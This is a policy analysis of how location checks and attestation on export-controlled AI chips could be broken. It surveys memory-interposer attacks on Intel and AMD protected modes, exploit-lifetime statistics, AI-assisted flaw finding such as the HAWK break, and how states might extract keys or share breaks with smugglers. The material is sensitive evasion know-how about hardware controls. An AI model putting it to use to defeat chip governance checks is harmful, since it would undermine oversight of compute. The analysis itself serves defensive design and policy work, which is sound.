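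Devices that removed HDCP reached the market, though it is unclear whether they relied on the published key. In 2016 a seller called Ace Deal agreed to pay $5.2 million to settle a lawsuit over them, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). LegendSky, another company that Intel's subsidiary and Warner Brothers sued, said its product only lowered the signal to an older version of HDCP, as TechRaptor reported. The newer version did not depend on the leaked master key, but new players still had to work with old televisions, which left a way to get around the newer version's protection.

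Lawsuits could contain the damage from the HDCP leak because the manufacturers that mattered had brands to protect and wanted to sell in the United States. A smuggler of AI chips is already breaking the law through a company he intends to abandon, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter him. Governed chips could avoid a similar break, in which one leaked master key compromises every device, only if each chip had its own unrelated key.

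### Attacks on protected computing

The closest public tests of a governed chip's defences are attacks on server processors. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are protected modes that encrypt a customer's data in memory, so that even the server's owner should not be able to read it. The processor also signs an attestation that the protection is on. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that these modes separate the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it. A governed chip needs the same separation because its owner runs it while someone else relies on its reports.

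Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also have a protected mode, called confidential computing. A customer verifies it through attestations from both the processor and the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A break of the processor can therefore affect the GPU even if nobody has broken the GPU itself.

Academic researchers published three attacks on these modes in the autumn of 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. Each requires the attacker to open the server and attach a small device to its memory.

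| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Result | Effect shown on Nvidia's protected mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Access to protected data | None |
| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Stolen attestation key | None |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with current DDR5 memory | Stolen Intel attestation keys, and other secrets on AMD | Work ran unprotected but passed the check |
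| DDRop, 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Altered protected data and, on TDX, forged attestations | None |

A team at the Belgian university KU Leuven and colleagues elsewhere developed Battering RAM after publishing a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed, according to KU Leuven. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics and used it to extract a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

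The same group then extended its work to the newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They report taking keys from fully updated Intel machines, which still had Intel's highest trust rating. With these keys they passed Nvidia's check while running work on an unprotected GPU. They also presented a different computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

TEE.fail did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. A location check that requires one particular GPU to sign with its own key would therefore survive this attack, because an answer borrowed from another GPU would only prove where the other GPU was. A check would be more vulnerable if it relied on the server's processor to vouch for the software that reports the location. The risk would also depend on whether the checker kept a register of individual chips. Chuang and colleagues could use one stolen Intel key to sign for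 any number of machines, because the services they attacked checked only that a genuine Intel chip had signed, not which one.

### What the cheap equipment means

Security experts had overestimated what such attacks cost. Earlier work had put the equipment for tapping a server's memory at around $170,000, more than 170 times what Chuang and colleagues spent. The Commerce Department could make the same mistake under the bill in Congress that would have it estimate the cost of defeating a governed chip "at-scale". An estimate based on the price of new laboratory equipment could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

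The price of the parts is a poor guide to the cost of finding a break. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for each device, excluding research and assembly labour. Nine people from four institutions worked on the attack. If each spent a third of a year on it, at a full cost of $150,000 a year, the research would have cost $450,000. The team has released the board designs and firmware for free, so anyone repeating the attack on 1,000 servers would pay nothing for the research and $159,000 for parts, plus the labour of fitting them.

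Published attacks also make the next ones easier to find. Battering RAM's approach worked only on older memory, because the redesign of DDR5 happened to block it. Less than a year later, some of the same researchers had found one that worked on DDR5. DDRop's device also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice.

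### The makers' reply and the repairs

Intel acknowledged that the attack in *TEE.fail* (2025) affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors, but maintained that such physical attacks are "out of scope". AMD takes the same view. Their position is that they never promised the protected modes would withstand someone who can open the server, and that customers must choose a cloud company with well-guarded buildings. This is a fair answer for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help with a governed chip, whose owner may be the attacker.

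Intel has told the researchers that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. Its older desktop version of SGX resisted these attacks better, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte for the server version, and Intel has discontinued it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. AMD announced a tamper-resistant range of its Versal chips in November 2026, but these are for security-critical equipment.

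Makers do accept responsibility for attacks that need no physical access, and researchers have found several. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) showed that software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An update can't replace a secret built into the chip, so anyone who has extracted it could keep signing as that chip. *Mior* (September 2026) showed that whoever controls an AMD server could forge valid attestations, also with software alone. Attacks like these spread more easily than DDRop because nobody has to open a server.

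Users have started to check where the machines are. Chuang and colleagues report that services which relied on attestation have moved towards accepting only processors in secure cloud data centres. In Sakurai's version, an organisation signs a list of its own processors' identity numbers, and a customer checks the number in the attestation against that list. The check takes about five milliseconds.

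Sakurai's scheme would not secure location checks on governed chips, because it assumes that no attacker can touch the organisation's machines. Cloud customers trust an attestation because they know where the machine is, whereas a location check relies on the attestation to establish where the machine is. If a front company in Malaysia signed the list for its own GPUs, the list would not be useful evidence that they were still in Malaysia.

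### Should researchers publish?

Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, telling the maker first and waiting for a fix before they publish. Microsoft defended this approach on the day of the Shadow Brokers' leak. Supporters of full disclosure would publish at once. They argue that makers repair flaws faster once they are public, and they accept that attacks will increase in the meantime because the attacks put pressure on the maker. Bilge and Dumitras note that makers give priority to flaws that are public or about to be.

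Neither argument works well for a flaw that nobody can patch. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop in advance, but no waiting period would have let the companies repair processors already in use. The case for publishing such a flaw depends mostly on the benefit to customers. A company that believes its data is safe from its cloud provider can move the data, demand better-guarded buildings or stop sending it, but only if it knows of the danger. The low price of the equipment strengthens this case, because an intelligence service could presumably have found the same weakness and would have told nobody.

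The case against publishing is stronger when researchers release working designs and code along with the finding. Customers can decide whether to rely on a protection once they know that it fails, and perhaps on which processors. A circuit-board file helps other researchers confirm the result, but it also helps attackers who could not have designed the board themselves. DDRop released its designs and code, so access is now a bigger obstacle to carrying out the attack than expertise.

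The case against releasing tools is stronger for governed chips than for other secure hardware. No customer's data is at risk, and the owners who would download the tools are the ones the check is meant to constrain. A researcher can privately warn the maker and the government that relies on the check, the two parties that need to know. But either might prefer not to act. Nvidia could lose export licences if it admitted that its location check had failed, and officials might not want to admit that they had relied on it when approving sales.

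Open publication would also favour China, because under its reporting rules its government learns of flaws that Chinese researchers may not freely publish. An American who published the method would make it available to China's state hackers. Announcing that the check fails on certain chip models, without the method, would warn the US government not to rely on it there, but even that would encourage other laboratories to look for the flaw.

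## How long a break stays with one holder

Even if a holder never sells, shares or loses a break, somebody else can find the same weakness. In 2017, two groups of American researchers measured how often this happens with software. Their best-known figures differ by a factor of two, and neither group studied chips.

### An exploit maker's records

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, draws on the files of BUSBY, a pseudonym for a private group that finds weaknesses and builds exploits for them. Some of its staff had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its stock of exploits is a fair stand-in for what a well-equipped state might hold.

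The files covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each one, searching the public record for signs that an outsider had found the same flaw. They counted a flaw as dead once an outsider made it public, even if the outsider took it for an ordinary programming error. By March 2016 about 40 per cent of the flaws were dead.

Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years for the 127 exploits with usable dates. A quarter would be dead within 18 months and half within about five years, but a quarter would last more than nine and a half years. The longest-lived exploits were still secret, so averaging only the dead ones would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart instead used the method that medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

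*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* also estimates what share of a stock dies over time if the holder regularly throws out the dead exploits. The median was 5.76 per cent over a year and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. The yearly figure is much lower than the lifetimes imply. If the risk of death is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of 1 ÷ 6.9, or about 14.5 per cent a year. The gap is probably due to differences in counting. A median ignores a few very bad years, and the stock included exploits that the lifetime estimate left out, because their status was uncertain or unrelated code changes had disabled them.

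The sample has biases in both directions. BUSBY held back 20 to 30 exploits for current operations, and most of those were presumably still secret, so the true lifetimes may be longer. But if a foreign intelligence service found one of the flaws and kept quiet, the analysts would have counted it as alive. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the related objection that how often zero-days become public is not quite what worries critics most.

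Once BUSBY had a promising flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. It finished 71 per cent of its exploits within a month, though the slowest took 955 days. These times leave out finding the flaw, which researchers said usually takes longer. Someone else who finds the same flaw is therefore often only about three weeks from a usable break.

BUSBY also bought nine exploits from outsiders. Code changes disabled two of them, and the other seven lasted an average of 521 days. Seven is a tiny sample, but one would expect bought exploits to be short-lived, since the seller still knows the flaw and may have other customers.

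### Flaws that two people reported

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from software makers' lists of reported flaws. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7 per cent.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
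| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These figures come from the October 2017 revision. The July version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated by itself. The OpenSSL figure is almost worthless because the library's records can miss rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for about three years, but the records credit only one team.

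The count stops when the maker publishes a fix, because nobody gains much by reporting a known flaw. That makes the rates too low. But some of the double finds were not really independent. A researcher who sees a colleague announce several flaws in one program may well look for flaws there next, and Herr and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

### Why the rates differ

BUSBY's rate is the chance that the public finds a flaw that a skilled private group already has, whereas the rate in *Taking Stock* is the chance that two people who report flaws to makers find the same one. Many of those people use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, and people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit makers look for different flaws and use different techniques. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes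 for finding flaws, are consistent with this. Its customers received duplicate reports of 16.9 per cent of the most serious flaws and 28.1 per cent of those one level down.

The gap is widest in the first months. BUSBY lost less than 1 per cent of its stock in 90 days, but within three months other people had also reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws. This is probably partly because a new tool or a fashionable target can lead several people to find the same flaw at about the same time.

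After a year the gap is much smaller, at least with BUSBY's lifetimes. A constant annual rate of 14.5 per cent gives a 13.5 per cent chance of death within 12 months, close to the 12.7 per cent in *Taking Stock*. The match is partly coincidental, because the studies counted different things, but it is a reason not to rely on 5.76 per cent alone.

### Flaws in silicon

Neither sample seems to include a flaw in silicon. The nearest case is a weakness in the software that runs in the protected area of Qualcomm's phone chips, which guards secrets much as an AI chip guards its attestation key. The researcher Gal Beniamini found it, and so did Qualcomm's own staff. Unlike silicon, that software can be replaced with an update.

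Exploit makers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because the code changes, and that independent discovery is a less common cause. Code changes rarely affect a flaw in silicon, so it should usually last longer. The closest equivalent in BUSBY's files is an "immortal" flaw, the study's term for one in a product that its maker no longer updates. About 6 per cent of the exploits used such flaws, but the lifetime estimate excludes them.

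Outsiders could find a silicon flaw faster or slower than a software flaw. Few people can afford to experiment on data-centre GPUs, which slows discovery. But those who can will all study the same small part of the chip, which speeds it up, and at least three groups found the Nintendo Switch's flaw within about a year. The shortage of searchers probably matters more than this overlap as long as there is little to gain from a break.

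### The chance that a secret lasts

Suppose *n* parties hold a break, and each has a yearly rate *p* of losing it through theft, a leak or capture. Outsiders find the same weakness at a yearly rate *r*. The secret is then exposed to a total rate of *np* + *r*, and if that rate stays constant, the chance that the break is still secret after *t* years is

exp(−(*np* + *r*)*t*)

If *p* is 0.02, *r* is 0.05 and *t* is five years, the chance is exp(−0.35), or about 70 per cent, for one holder and exp(−0.75), or about 47 per cent, for five. These inputs are illustrative. The 0.05 is close to BUSBY's median year, but nobody has measured *p*. The thefts from the NSA and Trenchant show that *p* isn't zero, but holders who keep their secrets go unreported.

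The table keeps *p* at 0.02 and varies the rate at which outsiders find the weakness.

| Yearly rate at which outsiders find it | 1 holder | 5 holders | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (very few searchers) | 86% | 58% | 13% |
| 0.05 (about BUSBY's median year) | 70% | 47% | 11% |
| 0.145 (BUSBY's average lifetime) | 44% | 29% | 7% |
| 0.25 (about the Android rate) | 26% | 17% | 4% |

If outsiders rarely find the weakness, the secrecy of a break depends almost entirely on how many parties hold it. Sharing a break with four allies cuts its chance of staying secret for five years from 86 to 58 per cent in the first row of the table, but only from 26 to 17 per cent in the last.

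Several of the formula's assumptions fail in practice. Five agencies that buy from one contractor behave more like one holder than five, so holders don't lose their breaks independently. Outsiders' searches also depend on the holders, because people start looking for a break when they hear a rumour that somebody has broken a chip.

The number of holders also changes, sometimes unnoticed. A rival service that finds the weakness and keeps quiet becomes another holder, with its own chance of losing it. A government that thinks it is the only holder may therefore be using too low a value of *n*.

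Some breaks are also more likely than others to be found by outsiders. Ablon and Bogart found that a constant rate fitted BUSBY's exploits reasonably well, but a stock may still contain both easily found and hard-to-find breaks. Suppose outsiders find half of all breaks at a rate of 0.29 a year and the other half at 0.01, and ignore leaks. After five years, 23 per cent of the easy half and 95 per cent of the hard half would still be secret, or 59 per cent overall, compared with 47 per cent if all breaks were found at the average rate of 0.15. Four-fifths of the breaks still secret would come from the hard half, so a break that has stayed secret for five years is more likely than a new one to stay secret for the next five.

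### AI and the cost of searching

AI models mainly change *r*, because they make searching cheaper for everyone. Pesoli and colleagues (2026), who study the economics of zero-days now that AI models are good at finding them, split the cost of finding a flaw into two stages. A model first produces candidate reports, most of which may be wrong, and someone then checks them. The cost per real flaw is the total cost of both stages divided by the number of reports that turn out to be correct.

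Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports at $20 each, a specialist spends two hours checking each one at $100 an hour, and one report in ten describes a real flaw. The total is $220,000, or $2,200 per flaw. If the model were free, each flaw would still cost $2,000. But if the model could also do the checking, for another $20 a report, each flaw would cost $400. How far the identification cost falls therefore depends largely on how much of the checking still needs a person.

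The result of testing a claimed break of a chip is fairly easy to judge, since the chip either gives the false answer or doesn't. But each test needs a chip and perhaps a laboratory, and a better AI model doesn't make those cheaper.

Firefox shows how much the search for flaws has already changed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, while *Taking Stock* counted 472 serious Firefox flaws over five years. The 2026 total includes less serious bugs, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but Mozilla credited 271 of the bugs to one AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and 180 of those were high-severity. Anyone who secretly held an exploit for one of the fixed flaws could no longer use it on updated browsers.

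Pesoli and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the near term, with the shortage shifting from people who find flaws to people who can review and ship the fixes. They take their broker prices from Crowdfense's 2024 list, so their paper can't show whether AI has since changed the market for finished exploits.

AI could also reduce *p*. A state that needs one researcher and a model instead of a team of ten has fewer people who might sell the result. It would need to run the model on its own computers, though, or the company hosting the model would have a record of the work.

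### The HAWK attack

The cost of a discovery is almost never published in this field, but it was for a recent one about HAWK. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for signing a message so that anyone can check who signed it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency, NIST, was considering it as a standard. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

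Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked an attack in about 60 hours, with about $100,000 worth of model use. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped to organise the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one made the decisive idea work after another had rejected it as infeasible.

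HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and an attacker has to find unusually short steps between the points. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) showed that a symmetry of this lattice lets an attacker search a much smaller one, with 257 dimensions instead of 1,024 for HAWK-512. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), this cuts the estimated work from 2^150 steps to at most 2^108, a factor of at least about four trillion. That is still far too much work for any computer, but Anthropic recovered working keys for HAWK-256, a small test version. The designers could have restored the lost security by roughly doubling the key size, but HAWK would then have been too inefficient to compete. They withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published.

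The $100,000 is a low estimate of the identification cost because it leaves out the researcher's pay and unsuccessful searches of other schemes. If one such project in five succeeded, the expected cost per success would be $500,000. The model also started from other people's work. Two cryptographers, Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that a suitable symmetry would allow such an attack, though they knew of none in HAWK. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that van Gent now thinks only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

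Anthropic would not have had the weakness to itself for long. It told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's if four unproved assumptions had held. Saarinen (2026) reports in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that he tested it with AI models in about two days and found that one assumption failed. An anonymous paper dated 17 July described a different, weaker attack, which its author later said GPT-5.6 had produced with little human help. According to Leiden University, a human researcher reached results similar to Anthropic's in the week of the announcement, though by then it was public that HAWK had a weakness.

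HAWK had been public since 2022. Outsiders found no successful attack for more than three years, then found several in about five weeks. A constant *r* describes that history badly. Better models were one cause of the rush, but NIST had also asked in May for more study of the assumption that failed. A governed chip might have a similar history if a government made its location check compulsory, since that would give many people a reason to look for a break at the same time.

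HAWK is a poor guide to how hard it is to extract a key from silicon, because its design was public, the work was mathematical, and the model could test its ideas on an ordinary computer. But a chip's attestation is a digital signature, so anyone who found a practical attack on the chip's signature scheme could forge its attestations without opening it. No chip is known to be at risk from such an attack, and HAWK was never in use. But a software update can't correct a flaw in a signature scheme, and some hardware already in use can't switch to another scheme, as *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out.

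### Who searches first

If searching for breaks becomes cheaper, each holder can expect to keep a break to itself for less time. In the table above, raising *r* from 0.05 to 0.25 cuts the chance that a single holder's break stays secret for five years from 70 to 26 per cent. Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that holders would then use their breaks sooner and exploits would sell for less.

However, the maker can use the same models before it sells anything. It also has the design files, which an attacker must steal or reconstruct. Saarinen expresses the hopeful view that "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". HAWK supports this, since its weakness came to light before any product depended on the scheme.

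A chip maker has to search for flaws very thoroughly before production, because it can't repair them in the silicon afterward. Suppose the protected part of a new chip has ten usable flaws and the maker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. At 99 per cent per flaw it is still about 10 per cent. A simpler design would also help. With only two flaws, the 90 per cent search would miss at least one 19 per cent of the time.

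The attackers' models will also keep improving while the chip is in use, but the maker's search ends when production starts. The problem is worst for chips already in data centres, because their makers designed them before such models existed. Firmware is more hopeful, because the maker can keep searching for flaws and fixing them after the sale.

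## What one state's break does to governed chips elsewhere

When a state breaks a governed chip, the same chip model is usually running in many countries where nobody has broken it. How the break affects location checks in those countries depends a good deal on the numbers involved.

### Cost per unlocked chip

A state that spends *F* to find a break and *m* to apply it to each of *N* chips pays *F*/*N* + *m* per chip. Suppose, using invented figures, that *F* is $50 million, two and a half times the highest price a broker has advertised for a phone exploit, and *m* is $200. A state with 10,000 chips would pay $5,200 per chip, of which $5,000 is for research. A smuggler with 100 chips who had to do the same research would pay about $500,000 per chip, so he wouldn't start.

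If the state sells him the break for $500,000, including training for his technicians, his cost falls to $5,200 per chip, the same as the state's. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a break that needs $20,000 of work on every chip.

| User | Chips | Cost of getting the break | Per chip if *m* is $200 | Per chip if *m* is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that finds the break | 10,000 | $50 million | $5,200 | $25,000 |
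| Smuggler who finds it himself | 100 | $50 million | $500,200 | $520,000 |
| Smuggler who gets it from the state | 100 | $500,000 | $5,200 | $25,000 |

When *m* is $20,000, the state's help still saves the smuggler almost half a million dollars per chip, but he can't make a profit. He spends $25,000 on top of the price of a new chip, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts at $30,000 for Nvidia's H100. The total of $55,000 is more than the chip is worth in China, which is $36,000 to $50,000 based on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's figures. When *m* is $200, he spends $35,200 and makes a profit at any price in that range. A state that wants the chips for its own use might pay $55,000 anyway, if it had no cheaper way to get the computing power.

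Sharing a break saves the recipient the cost of researching it but not the cost of applying it to each chip. A designer who can raise only one of these costs should therefore raise the cost per chip.

Those with few chips gain most from someone else's break. A state with 100,000 chips would pay $700 per chip to break them itself, and getting the break from an ally would save it at most $500 of that.

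The cost per chip also includes the chips destroyed in the process. Suppose a laboratory spends $2,000 on each attempt and ruins one chip in five. If each chip is worth $30,000, five attempts cost $40,000 in work and lost hardware, or $10,000 for each of the four surviving chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, name the success rate, the supply of equipment and the time per chip as the factors that decide whether a state could attack hardware on a large scale.

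### What a recipient could do with each kind of break

A recipient also needs the means to use the break, and the checker may be able to respond. The means needed and the responses available depend on the kind of break.

| Kind of break | Who could use it once shared | Would a distant checker notice? | Can the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on every chip | States, and the few firms with chip-analysis laboratories | Probably not, though an inspector might find marks on the chip | Only in new chips |
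| An attachable device | Any repair shop that can get the devices | Perhaps, if the device alters the timing or the reported settings | Sometimes by an update, otherwise only in new hardware |
| A firmware flaw | Anyone who controls the machine | Yes, once a fix exists and the checker rejects older versions | Yes, unless the flaw is in start-up code fixed at the factory |
| One chip's attestation key | Whoever holds the key, for that chip only | Only if the key answers from two places, or the chip fails to turn up for an inspection | No, but the checker can stop accepting the key |
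| The maker's signing key | Anyone with a copy, for every chip or message that relies on it | Not from the signature, though a register of sold chips would expose invented ones | Only by replacing the key, which may be impossible where the silicon contains it |

Extracting a key from the silicon belongs in the row for laboratory work. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that an attacker might reach the keys with instruments such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes. A written method for this work could save another state years, but a smuggler in Penang would have no use for it.

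A state that extracts the keys from 500 chips could give them to a smuggler without sharing its method. He could then fake the location of those 500 chips but no others. This only helps him if the chips survive the extraction.

A firmware flaw is much easier to share, because the state only has to send a file. Petrie and Aarne expect a state that finds one to be able to exploit it across its entire fleet. They also think a company trying to evade domestic rules might buy information about such flaws, preferring ones it could explain away if an inspector noticed.

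A stolen signing key is the worst case, but the maker can limit the damage in advance. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends giving each batch of chips its own authorisation key and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before any key can be used. If a maker has sold four million chips in batches of 100,000, a thief who steals one batch's key exposes 2.5 per cent of them.

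### Which attackers the designers had in mind

Petrie's off-switch is meant to raise the cost of attacking each chip. It would put thousands of small security blocks into every AI chip. Each block would stop a piece of logic that the chip needs unless the block had recently received a signed licence. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable the blocks without damaging the logic around them. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and each alteration succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, all the alterations would succeed on only 37 per cent of chips. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

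Petrie wants the design to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker he considers is a secret non-state project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. He treats defending against a state that openly unlocks its own chips as a more ambitious case. In the main design the chip holds only a public key, so an attacker who looks inside finds no secret to copy. A mistake common to every block would still let the same break work on other chips, so Petrie suggests mixing several block designs.

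He does not say how the licensing authority decides who should get a licence. If it relies on a location check, anyone who can fake a chip's location will receive genuine licences without tampering with the blocks.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has room for defences against sudden voltage changes and against eavesdropping on its power use. The concern about voltage is fair, but eavesdropping doesn't threaten Petrie's main design, which has no secret to leak. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rates location checks in software as achievable soon and off-switches as still needing research.

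Ansari also divides attackers by their means. Companies that want to avoid licence costs would mostly look for mistakes in firmware and logic. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack selected chips physically, with equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but Ansari thinks it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips individually. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor that a state's agents insert during design or manufacture, because it would reach a whole production run. Ansari concludes that protections need not be perfect, but defeating them should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with the rules, and tampering by a state should leave evidence, as it does with nuclear inspectors' seals and records.

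This standard is sensible, but it depends on laboratory attacks not scaling. Ansari argues that they don't but gives no measurements. A laboratory that takes a few chips apart may learn enough to find a flaw that lets it break into every chip of that model. Estimates of the cost per chip can also be badly wrong, as they were before the 2025 attacks on protected computing modes.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) want protection that even a determined state could not defeat. They would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and check how the owner uses the chip. If anybody tampered with the enclosure, the system would wipe its keys and could also disable the chip permanently. All the designs would be open, so that rival states could check them for backdoors.

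Under this plan, the second processor could require a firmware update every three months, say, and stop the chip if the owner did not install it. The owner could not stay on old firmware the way miners stayed on an old driver to escape Nvidia's mining limiter. A smuggler with a firmware break would lose it at the next update after the maker learned of the flaw, unless the break also disabled the update rule.

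Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this can work but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the rest in advanced AI development, counting from the day the maker starts work. A state that broke today's chips would have most of that period to use the break.

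In a more recent design, *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) would put a 5G radio inside the GPU's package and time its replies to a nearby mobile base station. The chip would receive short permits to compute, each of which lapses unless the chip passes the next check. They treat the chip's owner as the adversary and assume that he can control the power, the network and the building but cannot tamper with the package, so they do not consider a state laboratory that could.

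Within that assumption, they deal with a weakness that can be exploited without a break. A checker has to accept the slowest honest replies, so an attacker with a fast private cable can hide extra distance in the gap between the slowest and fastest replies, about 100 kilometres of cable per millisecond. In their simulations, the delay on an ordinary 5G connection varied by 39 milliseconds, enough to hide roughly the distance from Singapore to Shanghai, and their design reduced this to 2.6 milliseconds. They have not built the hardware, and they simulated a cell with no other traffic. A state could not easily pass on this kind of relay, because the recipient would need their own cable.

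Baker and colleagues are the most sceptical about protections inside the chip. They interviewed 18 experts and found that high-performance chips had a mixed security record at best. A graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 flaws found during 2024 in its own and AMD's protected modes and related technology. Nvidia had no bug bounty programme, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000 even for critical hardware flaws, while phone exploit brokers advertise payouts many times larger.

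Baker and colleagues call the remaining problems severe and unsolved. Chip makers earn more from speed than from security, and the same silicon has to provide both. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips that the other side or its suppliers might have designed or made. Baker and colleagues say existing features might be good enough, but they expect design flaws that nobody can repair without a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips.

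### A state that keeps its break secret

A state that keeps a break secret avoids prompting a repair and keeps its access to further chips. The United States now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 to China, so if a Chinese laboratory revealed a break, Chinese companies could lose their legal purchases as well as their smuggled ones. A state that stays silent loses little besides some goodwill from its partners.

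If only one laboratory in China can defeat the location check, the check in Malaysia would still work against a smuggler who supplies Russia or Iran. It would fail against one who supplies China, and most of the effort behind these checks is aimed at chips on their way there. The smuggler ships the chips to China, the laboratory extracts their keys, and a computer in Malaysia uses the keys to answer the check. The checker would see a normal Malaysian data centre. A governed chip's security therefore depends on the best laboratory it can be shipped to, whatever country it was sold in.

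The volume of smuggling could easily justify the research. Rajaraman and colleagues report that in October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment accusing him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. At $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, that would be about 7,500 chips, or more if many were cheaper gaming cards. At that volume, a break that took $50 million to develop and $200 per chip to apply would cost less than $7,000 per chip.

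The state would find this break harder to keep secret than one it used only inside its own laboratory. Unless the laboratory is near the landmark, the state has to send the keys to a computer that is, and somebody abroad has to run it. If an inspector found a small computer answering for several thousand absent GPUs, the checker would know that somebody had extracted the keys, though not how. The state could reduce this risk by using the break on fewer chips, and would probably do so anyway if each extraction cost $20,000.

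### A state that passes it to partners or smugglers

The state would have better reasons than money to share the break. A smuggler who can defeat the check himself can move chips without waiting for the state's laboratory, and the state's officials need not touch the shipments. A friendly government that cannot buy enough AI chips would also value the break, and if it had only a few hundred chips, it could never have paid for the research itself. Selling the break would be a poor way to recover the $50 million the state spent, because at $500,000 each it would need 100 customers, and any of them could give the break away.

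The main reason for a state not to share a break is that each new holder makes the secret harder to keep. A state that expected to need the break for years would do better to unlock chips for others without sharing the method.

For the countries in between, this situation is worse than a secret break in two ways. Smuggled chips can now reach any buyer, because the state doesn't control where its customers sell. Honest and dishonest data centres in the same country also give the checker identical answers, so the regulator can no longer use the check to decide which ones to visit.

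How quickly the check recovers depends on the kind of break. After a firmware flaw comes to light, the maker issues a fix, the checker stops accepting older versions, and honest owners update. A smuggler must either update and lose the break or drop out of the system. If he has claimed to be running those chips normally, his absence gives the regulator a reason to visit.

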